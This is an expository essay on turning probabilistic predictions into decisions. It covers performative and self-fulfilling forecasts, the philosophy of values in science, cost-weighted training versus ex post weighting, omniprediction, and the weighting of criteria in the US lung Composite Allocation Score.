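A model can have the right target and still give the wrong probability for a decision. Hospital records show what happened to patients under the care they received. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a model trained on such records, which learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients with asthma who needed that care.

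The two kinds of probability can lead to opposite actions. Suppose staff now move 90% of asthma patients and 10% of cancer patients to monitored beds, and the move helps the asthma patients a great deal but hardly helps the cancer patients. The figures are invented.

| Patient | Risk on the ward | Risk in a monitored bed | Risk in the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma | 40% | 5% | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5% |
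| Cancer | 20% | 18% | 0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 20% = 19.8% |

Suppose a deterioration is 10 times as bad as a move to a monitored bed. If the monitored bed prevented every deterioration, the hospital should move anyone whose risk of deteriorating was at least 10%. Going by the risks in the records, it would leave the asthma patient on the ward and move the cancer patient.

Now take the risks given each action. The asthma patient's expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 on the ward and 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 in a monitored bed. The cancer patient's is 2 on the ward and 2.8 in a monitored bed. The hospital should do the reverse in both cases. In general, with *p*₀ for the risk without the action and *p*₁ for the risk with it, acting is worthwhile when

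(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × cost of the outcome ≥ cost of the action.

Calculators that guide the use of cholesterol-lowering statins have the same problem if developers fit them to populations in which some people already take statins.

Sometimes one probability is enough to make a decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of carrying an umbrella, which does not affect the rain and has a known benefit. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug, however, needs to know how the patient would fare both with it and without it.

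Many public programmes rely on one probability even though their decisions resemble the doctor's. In the United States, one scheme predicts how long unemployed people will claim benefits and requires those with the longest predicted claims to take part in employment services. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 study of the scheme, which found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. An agency may still want to serve the people with the worst prospects, even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good moral reasons for this, but they want agencies to argue for it openly instead of presenting it as efficiency.

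Estimating what an action does is much harder than predicting what usually happens, because nobody can observe the same patient both in a monitored bed and on the ward. The analyst has to compare similar patients who received different care, and the records must contain whatever influenced the staff's choice of care. If nurses move patients who look unwell to monitored beds and nobody records how they looked, monitored beds will seem more dangerous than they are. A randomised trial avoids this problem but takes time and money, whereas hospitals already have billing data.

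### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast is an action that can change the outcome. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk on the ward and a 5% risk in a monitored bed, and staff move anyone with a published risk of at least 10%. If the software reports 20%, staff move the patient and the risk becomes 5%. If it reports 5%, they leave the patient on the ward and the risk is 20%. Any single number it reports will be wrong. If it instead reports both risks, 20% on the ward and 5% in a monitored bed, the forecast is correct whatever the staff do.

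In other cases a forecast directly affects what the people who hear it do. Suppose a bank's depositors will rush to withdraw their money if a respected forecaster puts the bank's chance of failure above 50%, and will otherwise leave it there. The bank has a 99% chance of failing if they rush to withdraw and a 5% chance if they don't. A forecast of either 5% or 99% would therefore be correct once published.

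Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues gave a general account of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if, among the available models, it has the lowest average error on the data that arise after its release, so that retraining on those data would return the same model. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain technical conditions. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when each model is scored on the data that arise after its own release.

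Both bank forecasts are stable, but only the 99% forecast minimizes expected squared error. A correct forecast *q* has an expected squared error of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast, because a near-certain collapse is easier to predict than a probable survival. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore publish 99% and ruin the bank. More evidence about the bank would not help choose between the forecasts, since each would be correct if published. The forecaster needs a preference about whether the bank survives, because publishing a forecast decides that outcome.

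Later work makes accuracy look like an even weaker guide. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be calibrated on the outcomes it shapes and still have the largest possible error on them. For example, a forecast of 50% could make an event equally likely to happen or not. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that if doctors withhold treatment from patients with poor predicted survival, those patients die sooner and the model still appears to work. They also show that a model well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because the outcomes have not changed.

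One response is to measure the forecast's effect on the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction as one of the outcome's causes. In ordinary records, a single model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same characteristics, so the prediction's effect is hard to separate from the effect of those characteristics unless someone varies the predictions. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for stability altogether and argues that institutions should keep supervising and revising their models. The bank example supports this objection only in part, by showing that stability does not make a forecast acceptable.

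Forecasts do not always have much effect. Wisconsin schools use a system that predicts which pupils will drop out, but a study that Liu and colleagues cite suggests it did little or nothing to help pupils succeed.

### Can a scientist stop at the probability?

Philosophers of science debated where values enter a prediction long before AI decision systems existed. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

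Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report probabilities and leave decisions to others, without accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. He pointed out that a single hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no one standard of acceptance could suit them all. Similarly, software that reported only "high risk" or "low risk" would impose one threshold on hospitals that weigh false alarms and missed cases differently.

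Rudner had already considered this reply in the 1953 paper. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and must have judged the evidence for it sufficient. The developers of a risk model also have to judge whether their evidence is sufficient when they stop collecting data and release the model. They should demand more testing of a model for intensive care than of one that filters junk mail.

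Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. Developers who are unsure of a probability can include that doubt in the number they report. If they think a group's true rate of deterioration is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, they can report 20% for the next patient, which is all a decision about that patient requires. This answers Rudner's objection in principle, but in practice developers must still decide which possibilities to consider and when to stop checking.

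In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that value judgments enter research before anyone calculates a probability. One of her cases was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour risks needless regulation, while counting it as harmless risks leaving people exposed. These decisions shape the data that scientists use to calculate probabilities, so Jeffrey's division of labour comes too late to keep values out. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not take the place of evidence, so a pathologist must not call a slide clean because the manufacturer would prefer it.

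Her argument applies to a model that outputs only probabilities, because somebody has to label the cases it learns from. Suppose that of 100 similar patients, 15 clearly deteriorate and another 10 have a brief fall in blood oxygen that doctors could classify either way. A model trained on the strict definition gives these patients a risk of 15%, and one trained on the broad definition gives 25%. Both models are calibrated against their own records, but a hospital with a threshold of 20% would move the patients under the broad definition and not under the strict one. Adjusting the threshold would not fully fix this, because a single probability does not show how much of the risk comes from the milder events. The developers could predict clear and doubtful cases separately and let each hospital weight them, but they would still have to decide how far blood oxygen must fall before a case counts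 as doubtful.

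## Training the predictor with or without the user's costs

Once developers have chosen a target, they need a loss function, the score that training minimises. The hospital that counts a missed case as nine times worse than a false alarm could build that ratio into the loss by weighting errors about patients who deteriorate nine times as heavily as errors about those who do not. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this preference embedding. The hospital could instead train without its costs and apply them to the finished predictions, by moving anyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, call this ex post weighting.

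Developers often build the user's costs into training, either by multiplying the loss on the more important cases or by adding extra copies of them to the training data. This seems sensible, because a model that is penalized more for missing a sick patient ought to get better at finding sick patients.

### What a loss function rewards

A loss function is a proper scoring rule if a model gets its lowest expected loss by reporting the true probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, also called log loss, which charges −log *p* when the event happens and −log(1 − *p*) when it does not. For a patient with a 20% risk, the expected loss from reporting *p* is

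−0.2 log *p* − 0.8 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.2. Squared error, known in forecasting as the Brier score, is also proper. Absolute error is not. For the same patient, a report of 20% has an expected absolute error of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while a report of zero has an expected error of only 0.2. A model trained on absolute error would therefore learn to report zero for every risk below 50%.

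Weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss by *w*₁ when the event happens and by *w*₀ when it does not. For a patient with a true risk of *q*, the expected loss becomes

−*w*₁*q* log *p* − *w*₀(1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

and the report that minimises it is

*p* = *w*₁*q* / (*w*₁*q* + *w*₀(1 − *q*)).

With weights of 9 and 1, the best report for a patient with a 20% risk is 1.8/(1.8 + 0.8), or 69%. This is far too high as a probability, but a hospital with this model would act at the default cutoff of 50%, which the report reaches exactly when the true risk reaches 10%. In general, the report reaches 50% when *q* reaches *w*₀/(*w*₀ + *w*₁), which is the hospital's threshold if the weights have the same ratio as the costs. A second hospital with different costs loses no information, since anyone who knows the weights can convert 69% back to 20%.

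If training always found the true probabilities, the two methods would lead to the same decisions. They can differ only if the weights change what the model learns. Elkan conjectured in 2001 that putting costs into training would make little difference. A 2022 study by Vanderschueren and colleagues, which Autor and colleagues cite, concluded that including the costs at all matters more than the stage at which they are included.

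### A test on X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues trained neural networks with and without the user's costs on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. In the main tests, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. On the X-rays, they emphasised four conditions in turn. The rarest, pneumonia, appeared in 0.3% of the training images, and the most common, infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), appeared in 10.5%. On the photographs, they emphasised the hardest class to recognise, which was cats among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and maple trees among the hundred of CIFAR-100. They ran each procedure five times.

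They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to minimise. For the models trained without weights, they first converted the probabilities with the formula above, extended to many classes. They also measured classification utility, which gives credit for correct classifications in proportion to the weights. The table shows averages over the five runs.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ex post weighting | Reduction in loss | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
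| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had the lower average loss in every test. For pneumonia, it was ahead at every stage of training in every run. Its worst run beat the best run of weighted training in every test except infiltration, where the runs overlapped and utility did not change. Ex post weighting also cut the loss by 3.7% when each X-ray class was weighted by its rarity, a common way to handle unbalanced data.

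The effect on decisions was smaller than the effect on the loss, because a change in a probability alters a decision only when it changes which class ranks highest. The 27% improvement for cats was measured against a very small loss, and it raised utility by only a thousandth. The results still give developers reason to account for costs, because the unweighted models did significantly worse than weighted training when the researchers left their predictions unadjusted.

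Autor and colleagues explain the results by dividing a model's task into learning how likely each class is and choosing what to report. The loss weights guide the choice correctly, but they also change how much the loss falls when the model learns something, and training adjusts the network to lower the loss.

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, when half of them have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. Learning to distinguish the two halves cuts the expected log loss by 17%. Now suppose the loss gives a weight of 99 to patients who have the outcome and 1 to those who don't. The output that minimizes this loss is 98% for everyone before the model can distinguish the halves, and afterward 92% for the lower-risk half and 99% for the higher-risk half. The weighted loss falls by only 11%, because the outputs are all so close to 100% that it matters less which patient gets which.

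This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A user who counts a missed case as 99 times worse than a false alarm should act at a risk of 1%, and would treat the 10% and 50% patients alike, so it makes sense for a loss function that reflects this user's costs to put less weight on telling them apart. Autor and colleagues also point out that weighting strengthens the reward for learning at extreme probabilities, so it might help where early learning is easy. Pneumonia was so rare in their data that many of the relevant risks must have been close to zero. The experiments are weaker evidence for why weighted training did worse than for the fact that it did.

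### Gans's separation theorem

Gans, one of the economists who earlier divided decisions into prediction and judgment, asked when leaving users' costs out of training is better for every user, whatever those costs are. The argument has two parts, one about the value of predictions and one about how training produces them.

For any fixed action, the expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the probability *q*. A user who always takes the best action gets the highest of these lines at each *q*, which together form a convex curve, one that bends upward. Splitting patients at 50% into a group at 15% and a group at 85% therefore cannot make the user worse off on average, since the user can always ignore the split.

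Training, however, makes it costly to spread predictions out. Data and computing time are limited, and developers usually add regularisation, a penalty on complexity that discourages extreme predictions. Gans represents all this by supposing that training minimises

E[*H*(*Q*)] + *C*(*Q*),

where *Q* is the learned probability, which varies from patient to patient, *H*(*q*) is the lowest expected loss available at probability *q*, and *C* is the cost of learning. *H* curves downward for a proper scoring rule, so spreading the predictions lowers the expected loss. If embedding the user's costs makes *H* flatter, spreading the predictions achieves less, and training settles on predictions that have the same average but lie closer together.

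The proof uses the fact that each model minimises its own total, and so does at least as well on that total as the other model would. Adding these two inequalities cancels the learning costs, and what remains shows that the embedded model's predictions cannot be more spread out than the other model's. More spread never hurts a user who acts optimally, so training without costs is at least as good for every decision about the same outcome.

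Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm has a cost of 4, a missed case has a cost of 1, and half of all patients deteriorate. The threshold for acting is then a 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, probability of deterioration. A model trained without these costs gives half the patients a probability of 15% and the other half 85%. The user acts on the patients at 85%, with an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 each, and does not act on those at 15%, with an expected loss of 0.15 each. The average expected loss is 0.375 per patient.

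Now suppose that embedding the costs narrows the predictions to 30% and 70%. Neither reaches 80%, so the user never acts and loses 0.5 on average, the same as with no model. Lowering the threshold would not help, because acting on a 70% risk has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, against 0.7 for not acting. These predictions may be perfectly calibrated, but they group together patients whom the user needed to tell apart, and no later adjustment can separate them.

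The theorem depends on embedding the user's costs making *H* flatter, and whether it does depends on the scale of the weights. Weights of 9 and 1 produce the same reports as weights of 1 and 1/9, but they train the predictor differently because the loss changes scale while the penalty on complexity stays fixed. Gans shows that weighted cross-entropy is flatter than ordinary cross-entropy at every probability only if neither weight exceeds 1.

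Weights of 1 and 1/9 meet this condition, but only by reducing the loss from some errors and increasing it for none, so the model can be expected to learn less. With weights of 9 and 1, the loss is more curved at every probability, and the same reasoning favours embedding. With weights of 1.8 and 0.2, which average one, the loss is more curved for risks below 10% and flatter for risks above it, so the theorem does not show which approach is better. The weights that Autor and colleagues used on the CIFAR photographs also averaged one, so the largest was well above one. Their results agree with Gans's conclusion, but the theorem does not explain them.

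Gans also assumes that the outcome is a single yes-or-no event and that one of the two trained models is more informative than the other. Real models may each capture information that the other misses. And if the user has other information about the patient, the predictions that are more informative on their own may not be more informative when combined with what the user already knows.

Developers can check whether embedding narrows the spread of predictions in their own system by calibrating the predictions from both methods and comparing the two sets. If neither set is consistently more spread out, Gans's mechanism does not describe that system.

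Leaving out the user's costs still leaves a choice of loss function, because many scoring rules are proper. Cross-entropy rewards spread more strongly than squared error does, so by the same argument it should produce more informative predictions, as long as the scale stays fixed.

### When people misread the probabilities

The separation theorem also assumes that users can apply the best decision rule to the predictions without effort. Gans then drops this assumption and supposes that reading a prediction takes effort in proportion to the information it carries. Embedding makes the predictions less informative and therefore easier to use, so it becomes the better choice when the effort saved is worth more than the information lost. Busy staff might also ignore a detailed tool but use a simpler one.

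As Gans states, this reversal also requires that users have to accept the tool as supplied. If the developers can train the model without costs and then display "move" or "leave" instead of a probability, staff get the simplicity and the model keeps its information. In the example above, embedding the costs could not do better even with this restriction, because the squeezed predictions never change what the user does.

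Gans's main evidence that people struggle with probabilities is an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked them to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI model's predicted probabilities, and sometimes they saw the patient's clinical history, which the model did not use. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

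The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the model was confident that a condition was absent and reduced accuracy when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. The clinical history, in contrast, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

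Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the predictions and their own impressions came from the same X-ray, so they counted some information twice. The researchers conclude that unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI help or to the AI alone.

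The experiment shows that an accurate probability does not automatically lead to a better decision, but it gives much less support to embedding as the remedy. Gans, citing a 2023 version of the study, says that radiologists overrode confident predictions because of the mental effort of processing them. In the 2026 version, confident predictions were the ones that helped, and radiologists took only 4% longer when they had the model's predictions. Gans himself says that embedding would produce fewer confident predictions and more uncertain ones, which did harm in the experiment.

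### Training on the decision itself

The case for putting costs into training is stronger when the model is too simple to capture the real pattern. Suppose a hospital has 300 patients in three equal age groups, whose risks are 2%, 12% and 60% from youngest to oldest, and its model can split patients by age only once. Separating the oldest group gives the lowest log loss, with predictions of 7% and 60%. Separating the youngest group gives predictions of 2% and 36%. Both models are calibrated.

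The table shows the penalty each model would incur at the hospital with the 10% threshold and at the hospital with the 50% threshold, counting each false alarm as one point.

| Model | Missed case costs 9 (threshold 10%) | Missed case costs 1 (threshold 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sets the oldest apart (7% and 60%) | 166 | 54 |
| Sets the youngest apart (2% and 36%) | 146 | 74 |
| Tells all three groups apart | 146 | 54 |

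The model with the better log loss is the wrong one for the first hospital because it averages the middle group's 12% risk into a 7% estimate. These two simple models also violate Gans's assumption that one is more informative than the other, since each is better for a different hospital.

Decision-focused learning would find the better line for the first hospital by scoring each candidate model on the cost of the decisions it leads to. Merely weighting the classes nine to one in the log loss would still set the oldest patients apart, because log loss rewards better probabilities everywhere, even for distinguishing 12% from 60%, which doesn't affect what this hospital does.

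The method comes from operations research, where a forecast often feeds into a large planning problem such as routing a fleet of vans. Developers traditionally train a model to predict travel times and then compute the best routes from its predictions. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach in many applications. It also notes that minimising squared error may not minimise the cost of the resulting plan, and that small errors in the forecast can cause large errors in the decision.

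Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas developed a well-known alternative in *Smart “Predict, then Optimize”* (2022). As the prediction shifts, the decision stays the same and then changes abruptly, so the cost of the decision gives training no gradual slope to follow. They therefore trained the predictor on a substitute for that cost that does provide one.

Training with the user's costs offers less advantage as models improve. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Hu and colleagues that a model able to represent the true relationship can learn it from less data with plain squared error than with decision-focused methods. Decision-focused methods are therefore mainly useful when the model cannot represent that relationship. In the hospital example, a model that distinguishes all three groups does as well for the first hospital as the model designed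 around that hospital's costs.

Training on decisions also ties the model to one set of costs. If the second hospital adopted the model that sets the youngest apart, its costs would rise from 54 to 74. The outputs may not be usable as probabilities, since any number above 10% for the middle group leads the first hospital to the same decision and gets the same score.

### One predictor for many users

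In 2022, Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues proposed that a single predictor, which they called an omnipredictor, could serve many users. An omnipredictor is defined for a family of loss functions, one for each user, and a benchmark class of simple rules. Each user takes the predicted probability and chooses the action that minimizes their own expected loss. The result must be about as good for that user as the best rule in the benchmark class. If the benchmark consists of rules with one dividing line, the model that distinguishes all three age groups is an omnipredictor for both hospitals, and neither of the simpler models is.

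Calibration provides part of what an omnipredictor needs. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives the example of someone who loses one point by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and three by getting caught in the rain without one. They should carry it when the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other threshold would give a better total over those days, and the total will match what the forecasts implied. Someone who minds carrying an umbrella more can use the same forecasts with a higher threshold. But a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated, so forecasts must distinguish wet days from dry ones as well, which statisticians call sharpness.

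The umbrella example assumes that the stakes are the same every day. If umbrellas are useless in high wind, the forecasts must be calibrated separately on windy days and calm days. A bank that screens card payments has the same problem, since its threshold for refusing a payment falls as the amount grows. A fraud model that overestimates the risk of large payments and underestimates the risk of small ones could be calibrated overall and still lead the bank to refuse the wrong payments.

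Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. Researchers devised it to make predictions fair to different groups of people, and its definition does not involve anyone's costs. Gopalan and colleagues nevertheless proved that a suitably multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for a very broad family of loss functions. A 2023 paper proved a similar result from a weaker requirement called calibrated multiaccuracy, under which predictions must be calibrated overall and correct on average within each group.

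*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor doesn't need any of these properties. Suppose that half of all patients deteriorate, in a pattern too complicated for any rule in the benchmark class to detect. Predicting 50% for everyone is then about as good as any benchmark rule. Raising the prediction to 100% for exactly the patients who will deteriorate, and leaving the rest at 50%, moves no prediction away from the truth, so no user does worse and the result is still an omnipredictor. Its average prediction is now 75%, although only 50% of patients deteriorate.

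An omnipredictor therefore guarantees each user a decent result compared with the benchmark, but not accurate probabilities. A hospital that used these predictions to plan staffing would prepare for 75 of every 100 patients to deteriorate, when only 50 would.

A stronger condition, called loss outcome indistinguishability, rules this out. It lets a user estimate fairly accurately, from the predictions alone, how much better they will do by acting on them than by following a benchmark rule. Casacuberta and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, this condition does require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Users who only want good decisions can therefore rely on a weaker condition than users who also want to know in advance how good those decisions will be.

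Calibration takes a lot of data to verify. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) explains that checking whether 20% of the patients with a prediction of exactly 20% deteriorate requires many patients with that prediction, and the same is true of every other value. Recent methods therefore rely on weaker forms of calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses threshold calibration, which checks the predictions on each side of a cutoff together instead of one value at a time. This suits users who act on a threshold. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends omniprediction to outcomes with more than two classes, and *Panprediction* (2025) extends it to users who each care about a different subgroup.

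Some weaker forms of calibration are too weak to guide decisions reliably. Smooth calibration, for example, is easy to estimate but allows errors in neighbouring predictions to cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 9.9% for patients whose true risk is 20%, and 10.1% for an equal number whose true risk is zero. These predictions are nearly identical and correct on average, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated in the smooth sense. But a hospital with a 10% threshold would move all the safe patients and none of those at risk. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) proves that such failures can occur even when the smooth calibration error is arbitrarily small, and proposes adding a little random noise to the predictions before acting on them. The hospital would then move about half of each group, which is no worse than choosing patients from the two groups at random.

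## Asking people for the values: the weights in US lung allocation

When one predictor serves many users, each user has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and most people have never put numbers on such judgments. Elicitation means finding those numbers by asking people structured questions. A hospital choosing between two actions needs only one number, which is how many times worse one error is than the other. The rule that ranks patients for donated lungs in the United States needs several, because it weighs how soon patients would die without a transplant against how long they would live with one, and both against their age, blood type and distance from the donor.

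### Ways of asking

The standard gamble is an interview based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about middling outcomes. A patient chooses between living with lung disease for certain and an operation that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills. The interviewer varies *p* until the patient finds the two options equally good. If that happens at *p* = 0.8, life with the disease has a utility of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. This number can be used directly in an expected-utility calculation only if the patient's choices between gambles fit expected utility, and Allais's draw shows that many people's do not. Someone who is very reluctant to take any risk of death will give answers close to 1 for almost every condition.

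Time trade-off questions do not involve probabilities. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the disease, and an answer of seven gives a utility of 0.7. This calculation assumes every year counts the same. A patient who wants above all to attend a daughter's wedding in five years might refuse to give up any of the first five years and care little about the rest.

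In pairwise comparison, people compare the criteria themselves. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, devised by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, they say which of two criteria matters more and rate the difference from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). If someone rates urgency 3 against survival, and survival 2 against short travel, they should rate urgency 6 against short travel to be consistent. These ratings give weights of 67% for urgency, 22% for survival and 11% for short travel. If they answer 8 instead of 6, taking the geometric mean of each criterion's ratings averages out the inconsistency and gives weights of 69%, 21% and 10%. The questions are quick to answer, but the method treats a rating of 3 as exactly three times as important, and the questions don't specify how much urgency is being compared with how much survival.

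Discrete choice questions ask participants to choose between complete cases. One might be a patient who will probably die within a month without a transplant but would live three years with one, and the other a patient who could wait a year and would live six years after a transplant. Analysts then use a statistical model to find the weights that best fit many such choices. Because the cases state explicit amounts, the weights have a clear meaning. But the method needs many answers, and it assumes that people weigh everything in the description instead of focusing on one feature. Analysts can also fit such models to decisions that people have already made, but this raises other problems.

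### When a weighted sum is valid

Pairwise comparison produces a weighted sum, and so do most discrete choice studies. Each criterion *i* has a scale *x* that usually runs from 0 to 1, and a weight *w*:

U = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The scales can curve, so a step from 0.1 to 0.2 can represent a different number of days than a step from 0.8 to 0.9. But the criteria must not interact. With at least three criteria and some technical conditions, a sum of this kind is valid for ranking outcomes that are certain if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the levels of the others.

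Using a weighted sum to compare gambles requires a stricter condition, that preferences depend only on the chances for each criterion separately and not on which levels occur together. Length and quality of life don't meet this condition. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of twenty years in good health or one year in constant pain, and another gives an even chance of twenty years in constant pain or one year in good health. Both offer a 50% chance of twenty years and a 50% chance of good health, so any weighted sum must score them equally. Most people would prefer the first, because good health is worth more when it lasts longer. Health economists therefore usually multiply years by a quality weight instead of adding the two.

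A lung score that adds up points has the same limitation, because it gives a dying patient the same urgency points whether a transplant would add ten years of life or ten days. A patient who would gain only ten days gets fewer points for survival after the operation. But if the two scales have equal weight, a patient at the top of the urgency scale and the bottom of the survival scale gets the same total as a patient halfway up both.

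### From circles to a composite score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States, under the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). From 2005 it ranked lung patients by a Lung Allocation Score, which combined predicted survival over one year on the waiting list with predicted survival over one year after a transplant, and gave the first twice the weight of the second. By 2022, lungs were offered first to patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) notes that a patient at 248 miles could therefore get lungs ahead of a higher-scoring patient at 252.

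Even with better predictions, the network would have had to decide which patients to favour. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* that a score's ability to predict some outcome does not justify using it to allocate organs. The liver score they review puts the most urgent patients first, while one of the kidney scores gives priority to people likely to live longest after the operation.

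In March 2023 the network replaced the circles with a Composite Allocation Score, which adds up a patient's points for each lung offer. Patients get more points the fewer days they are expected to live in the next year without a transplant, and the more days they are expected to live in the five years after one. They also get points for having a blood type, antibodies or height that makes a match hard to find, for being under 18, for having donated an organ, and for "placement efficiency", which mostly means being close to the donor.

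### What 196 people said

The network had to choose the weights. In late summer 2020 it ran an exercise in which 196 participants rated the six criteria against each other in pairs, from 1 to 9. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of the participants and patients 31%. Those who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average. The results appear in Alcorn (2020), *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*.

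The groups disagreed, most sharply about the two medical criteria. The old score gave 67% of the weight to survival on the waiting list and 33% to survival after the transplant. The general public almost reversed this split, to 36% and 64%. Hospital staff stayed closest to it, at 56% and 44%, and were the only group to rank urgency first among all six criteria. Staff of the organisations that recover organs from donors ranked priority for people who had donated an organ first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last.

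The table compares the weights from the participants, the network's lung committee and the 2023 score. The participants' weights count each group equally, and the committee's come from the same exercise. The first column, intended as a baseline, comes from an analysis of past allocations.

| Criterion | Past allocations | Lung committee | Participants | 2023 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
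| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5% | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Has donated an organ | not included | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The committee's column adds up to only 91%. Alcorn also reports that the committee put 54% on the three equity criteria, which implies that the biology figure should be 19%.

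The participants' comments suggest that some of them were answering different questions. One said they would vote differently if the outcomes were longer-term, and another said one year after the transplant was too short a period to judge by. Someone who gave urgency the maximum rating of 9 admitted not exactly understanding the criterion it was compared with. These answers do not apply directly to a score that measures survival over five years.

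Another participant wanted the sickest patient to go first if expected survival was equal. Taken literally, this means urgency should only break ties. A weighted sum can't express that rule, because however small the weight on urgency, a large enough difference in urgency will outweigh a tiny difference in survival.

### A weight needs a scale

The old system's 81% weight for proximity partly reflects the wide range of distances the analysts used. A weight describes the value of moving from the bottom of a scale to the top, and their scale ran from a patient 4,415 nautical miles away, farther than surgeons might consider feasible, to one at the donor's hospital. Alcorn reports that over less extreme distances proximity still had the largest weight, but it was far below 81%.

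The percentage weight given to distance depends on the range of distances considered. Suppose a score subtracts one point for every 50 miles and awards up to 20 points for urgency. Over a range of 4,415 miles, distance can change the score by 88 points, or 82% of the total for the two criteria. Over a range of 500 miles, it can change the score by only 10 points, or 33%. The scoring formula is the same in both cases, so it ranks any two patients within 500 miles in the same order.

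The 2023 score's equal weights on urgency and survival are just as easy to misread. Under the old score, both scales covered one year and urgency had twice the weight, so a day of predicted life on the waiting list counted twice as much as a day after the transplant. Under the new score, each scale is worth 25 points, but the urgency scale covers 365 days and the survival scale about 1,826. A day on the waiting list therefore counts five times as much, on average, as a day after the transplant, even though the new weights look like a shift away from urgency. The score can still favour people with good long-term prospects, because patients' predicted survival can differ by years over the longer period.

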